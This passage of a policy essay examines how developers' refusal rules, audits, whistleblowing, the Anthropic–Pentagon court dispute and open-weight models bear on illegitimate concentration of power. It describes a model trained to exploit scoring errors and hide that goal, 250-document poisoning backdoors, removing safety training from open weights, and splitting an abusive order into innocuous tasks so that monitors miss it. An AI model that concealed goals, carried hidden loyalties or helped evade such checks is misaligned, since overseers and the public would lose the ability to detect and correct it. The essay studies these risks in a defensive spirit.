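Some developers build limits into their models as well as their contracts. Anthropic trains its general-purpose Claude models on a document called *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which tells them to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution's reasoning resembles the dependence premise. It says that Claude, when judging legitimacy, should consider whether the process is fair and open, and whether courts or elections could still check the resulting power. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists persecution and mass surveillance among the things OpenAI's models should never facilitate.

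*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general limit: AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, whoever gives the order. Its concern is "AI henchmen", agents that would carry out a crime as readily as any other instruction and that prison could not deter. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI systems could also use lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear rules.

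A workforce of such models would have an advantage over human soldiers, who have to guess whether their comrades will also refuse an order. If one copy refuses, nearly all the others will too. In the bargaining model, *p* would be close to 1 without anyone having to organise. But because the copies are alike, one successful trick or one round of retraining could make them all obey.

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it cheaply. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported removing the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for under $200. A government that runs a model on its own computers might be able to do the same, unless its contract or the supplier's security prevents it. Anthropic says its constitution covers only its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so outsiders can't assume a military version would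 refuse the same requests as the general-access models.

Leaders can also disguise an order by splitting it into tasks that look harmless. A president who wanted to detain the opposition could have one copy of an AI look up 200 home addresses, another plan bus routes, and a third draft a statement about a security exercise, without telling any of them the purpose. Human staff might work out the plan by talking to each other. A developer could have another model look for suspicious combinations of requests, but not on a classified network that the developer can't monitor.

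Even a perfectly law-abiding model would follow bad laws. It would have obeyed Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 unless its designers had told it to consider how the law was passed. It would also have trouble where judges disagree about the law, as they do about searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. In such cases, it could pause and send the question to a lawyer or court outside the agency, and refuse outright only when the order is clearly illegal.

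A model can refuse to help without warning anyone. *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to object or decline rather than take drastic action on its own, and for now it rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. This is sensible for a system that people can deceive with forged documents, but it leaves the warning to humans.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

Training a model to refuse would be useless if someone had also trained it to secretly obey a particular person. *AI-enabled coups* lists such hidden loyalties as one of its three risk factors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether auditors could find something similar, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that goal, then asked four teams who didn't know the goal to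 investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed to find it.

The result suggests that outside auditors need much more access than an ordinary customer gets. It is weaker evidence about a loyalty that stays dormant until a rare signal, because the hidden goal affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary conversations.

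Planting a backdoor in a model may also take little work. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. The number hardly changed between small models and ones more than twenty times larger. Producing gibberish is far simpler than serving a conspiracy, and the models tested were much smaller than today's best. Still, one employee could write 250 documents, so auditors should check who has been able to change the training data as well as how the finished model behaves.

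### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about a secret loyalty or a broken contract long before any auditor does, but companies have sometimes made it expensive for them to speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported on it.

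In 2025 California passed SB 53, which forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks mainly in terms of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI escaping its developer's control. A model trained to obey the chief executive would still be under her control, so it is unclear whether the law would protect an engineer who reported it before it did any damage. A law aimed at concentrations of power would need to explicitly mention hidden loyalties and unlawful government use.

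The chance of whistleblowing also depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider independently has a 5 percent chance of speaking up. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but if only five know, it is 23 percent. If better protection doubled each person's chance, the figure for five people would rise to 41 percent. When AI writes a company's code, fewer people need to know, so protection would have to keep improving to maintain the same chance of disclosure.

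### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The biggest test so far of a developer's rules began with the contract terms under which American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. These terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

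These limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) used the model, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once the department had deployed it. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it only from an insider.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law predates what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. The department replied that it didn't need a supplier's permission to do what the law already allowed.

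On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats were inconsistent, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

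Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, which no American company had ever received before according to Quartz (2026), followed on 3 March. The next day a senior official at the department emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

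By Anthropic's estimate, the penalty could have cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers asked whether it was safe to keep working with the company, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. When a government makes refusal this expensive for one supplier, other suppliers have a reason to agree.

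### Two courts and two statutes

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts, winning one and losing the other.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law |
| Whose sabotage or interference it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
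| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term that the department thought essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin also reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the measures violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The department had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but it later dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining reason was that it didn't trust the company, and officials had linked that distrust to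 Anthropic's statements in the press. Lin also held that § 3252 is about covert sabotage, not openly insisting on a contract term. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The appeals court considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had attributed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. The majority thought the president and the secretary should balance the risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain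 risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, and the phrase "any person" in one of them covers a supplier that isn't an enemy. But they also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives from much the same events, and they differed on how much to defer to the government. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

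Neither ruling gives developers a right to set limits on their products without losing business. The California decision protects a company that criticises the government. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the decision leaves open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are protected speech. A supplier that refused without publicly criticising the government might have a weaker case. The appeals ruling could also discourage developers from training models to refuse, because the majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as relevant to the risk. A model that refused only unlawful orders should be easier to defend, since the department asked only for lawful uses.

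For now the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the government-wide ban and the order for contractors to cut all ties are unlawful under the August ruling. MeriTalk described much the same division in April, after the courts' preliminary decisions. On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

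Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind. As of late November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

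### Whether a supplier should have a say

The government has a serious argument based on democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the military's budget, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another supplier forbade the army to defend an ally that the supplier's owner disliked.

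Developers' limits could also cause practical problems in wartime. The department said Anthropic had suggested that commanders could phone the company for an exception when a limit conflicted with an urgent operation, which would work badly during a missile attack. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke at the appeals hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". If those came halfway through a war, an army that had built its planning around one model couldn't easily replace it.

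Anthropic replied that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Nobody had to buy Claude, and a company that knows where its product fails has good reason to say so in the contract. On surveillance, Anthropic's argument depends on the gap between what older laws allow and what voters have approved.

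A person could think the department was right to reject Anthropic's terms but wrong to tell every contractor to stop dealing with the company. Lin said explicitly that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The deeper disagreement, about who should set the limits, depends a lot on how easily the government can replace the supplier. If only one company could provide AI good enough to run an army, its contract terms would bind the country almost like laws that nobody had voted for. If five companies could provide it, each one's terms would be closer to an ordinary condition of sale, and a company's refusal would be easier to justify but would prevent much less.

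Hegseth made this point when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

Congress could take the decision away from both sides by legislating on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same limits would then apply to every supplier, and a future Congress could change them.

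### Several suppliers and shared access

A government with several AI suppliers can get around a refusal more easily, because it needs only one of them to agree. If each of five companies independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing to help with an abuse, the chance that all five refuse is only 33 percent (0.8⁵). If the government punishes the first company to refuse, and each company's chance of refusing falls to 50 percent, the chance that all five refuse drops to about 3 percent.

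But using several suppliers protects better against a hidden loyalty. If an army required two models from different companies to approve any order to use force, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that both were disloyal would be 1 percent. The risks wouldn't be independent if the same president had pressured both companies, or if both models ran in one company's data centres. Armies also have to keep the second model working, which costs money and may slow them down.

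The people who oversee a government need good AI too. An inspector using a model two years out of date might fail to understand a surveillance system that the agency's newer model designed. A legislature could use the same models as the executive to read contracts, compare testimony with records and test what a system does. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

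The agreement depended on an agency that answers to the president. On the day of Trump's order, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies. A legislature or court that got its AI through such an agency could lose access during an investigation, so it should have its own contract, its own budget and a second supplier. Auditors would also need the right to see the agency's records, since even a capable model can't examine documents it isn't given.

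### Open-weight models as a counterweight

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so newspapers, opposition parties and foreign governments can keep using it if a supplier cuts them off, by choice or under orders. Outside researchers can also examine the weights for signs of a hidden loyalty without asking the developer's permission, though they often can't see the training data.

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates the gap from benchmark scores published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Benchmarks may miss weaknesses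 that matter in real work, and the comparison leaves out models that companies keep for themselves or share with only a few partners. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would provide its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and government agencies were among those with access.

A short lag between the leading models and open-weight ones is good for a newspaper, but it also weakens developers' rules. A government whose suppliers all refused could run an open-weight model, train away any remaining refusals and be only three to six months behind. If open-weight models were five years behind, a refusal by the leading companies would set the government back much further, but citizens would also have much worse AI than the government whenever those companies cooperated with it.

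The lag could also matter more in future. If AI research sped up fourfold, three months would bring as much progress as a year does today. A few people with the newest model might then gain an advantage that they could use before anyone else caught up.

### Why equal models don't give equal power

Even if everyone had the same model on the same day, those with more chips could do much more with it. Suppose a government has 100,000 AI chips, a campaign group has 10, and each chip can run 20 copies of the model. The government can run two million copies at once, enough to assign one to every resident of a large city, while the campaign group can run 200. The group could rent more chips, but mostly from the few companies that own the data centres, and those companies might refuse.

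The difference in the number of AI copies matters least when one good answer is enough. With a single copy, a tenant can find the mistake in an eviction notice, or a journalist can notice that a ministry's figures don't add up, however many copies the government runs. The difference matters most for work that grows with the number of people involved, such as watching a population, writing a personal message to every voter or searching all the country's software for flaws.

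Governments also have data that no model provides. The police know whose car passed which camera, and the tax office knows who is in debt. An open-weight model helps a protester read the surveillance law but doesn't give her access to what the police have on file about her. Uber similarly has data that its drivers lack, however good their AI is.

Access to AI also cannot stop physical force. A model might correctly advise a man that his arrest is illegal, but the officers can still take him away. AI can help him find a lawyer and tell thousands of others what happened, which may raise *p*. This helps only if a court will hear the case or enough people will act, so access to AI can add to the protection that courts and collective action provide but cannot replace it.

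### The risks of wider access

An open-weight model is hard for a government to suppress, and for the same reasons it is hard to recall when criminals misuse it. Once someone has removed its safety training, it may help with fraud, cyberattacks or perhaps a biological weapon, and the developer can't monitor the requests or close the user's account. The secret police of a small dictatorship can also download it, whereas until now they might have had to buy surveillance software from a foreign company that risked sanctions for selling it.

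Developers can reduce some of these risks before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data they used to train models. The models resisted extensive further training on the missing knowledge, and the filtering had little effect on their performance in unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the question. Filtering is also less suitable for preventing surveillance, because the ability to summarise a book also lets a model summarise an intercepted conversation.

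How these risks compare with the danger of concentrated power depends on the capability. A model that is good at analysing budgets and legal documents helps the public a lot and criminals very little. If a model could design a new virus, the harm done by one bad user among millions might outweigh all the benefits of wider access. A developer could give such a model to legislatures, courts and independent auditors, under security rules, without publishing its weights. Somebody would still have to choose the recipients, and if the government chose them, it could leave out the people most likely to investigate it.
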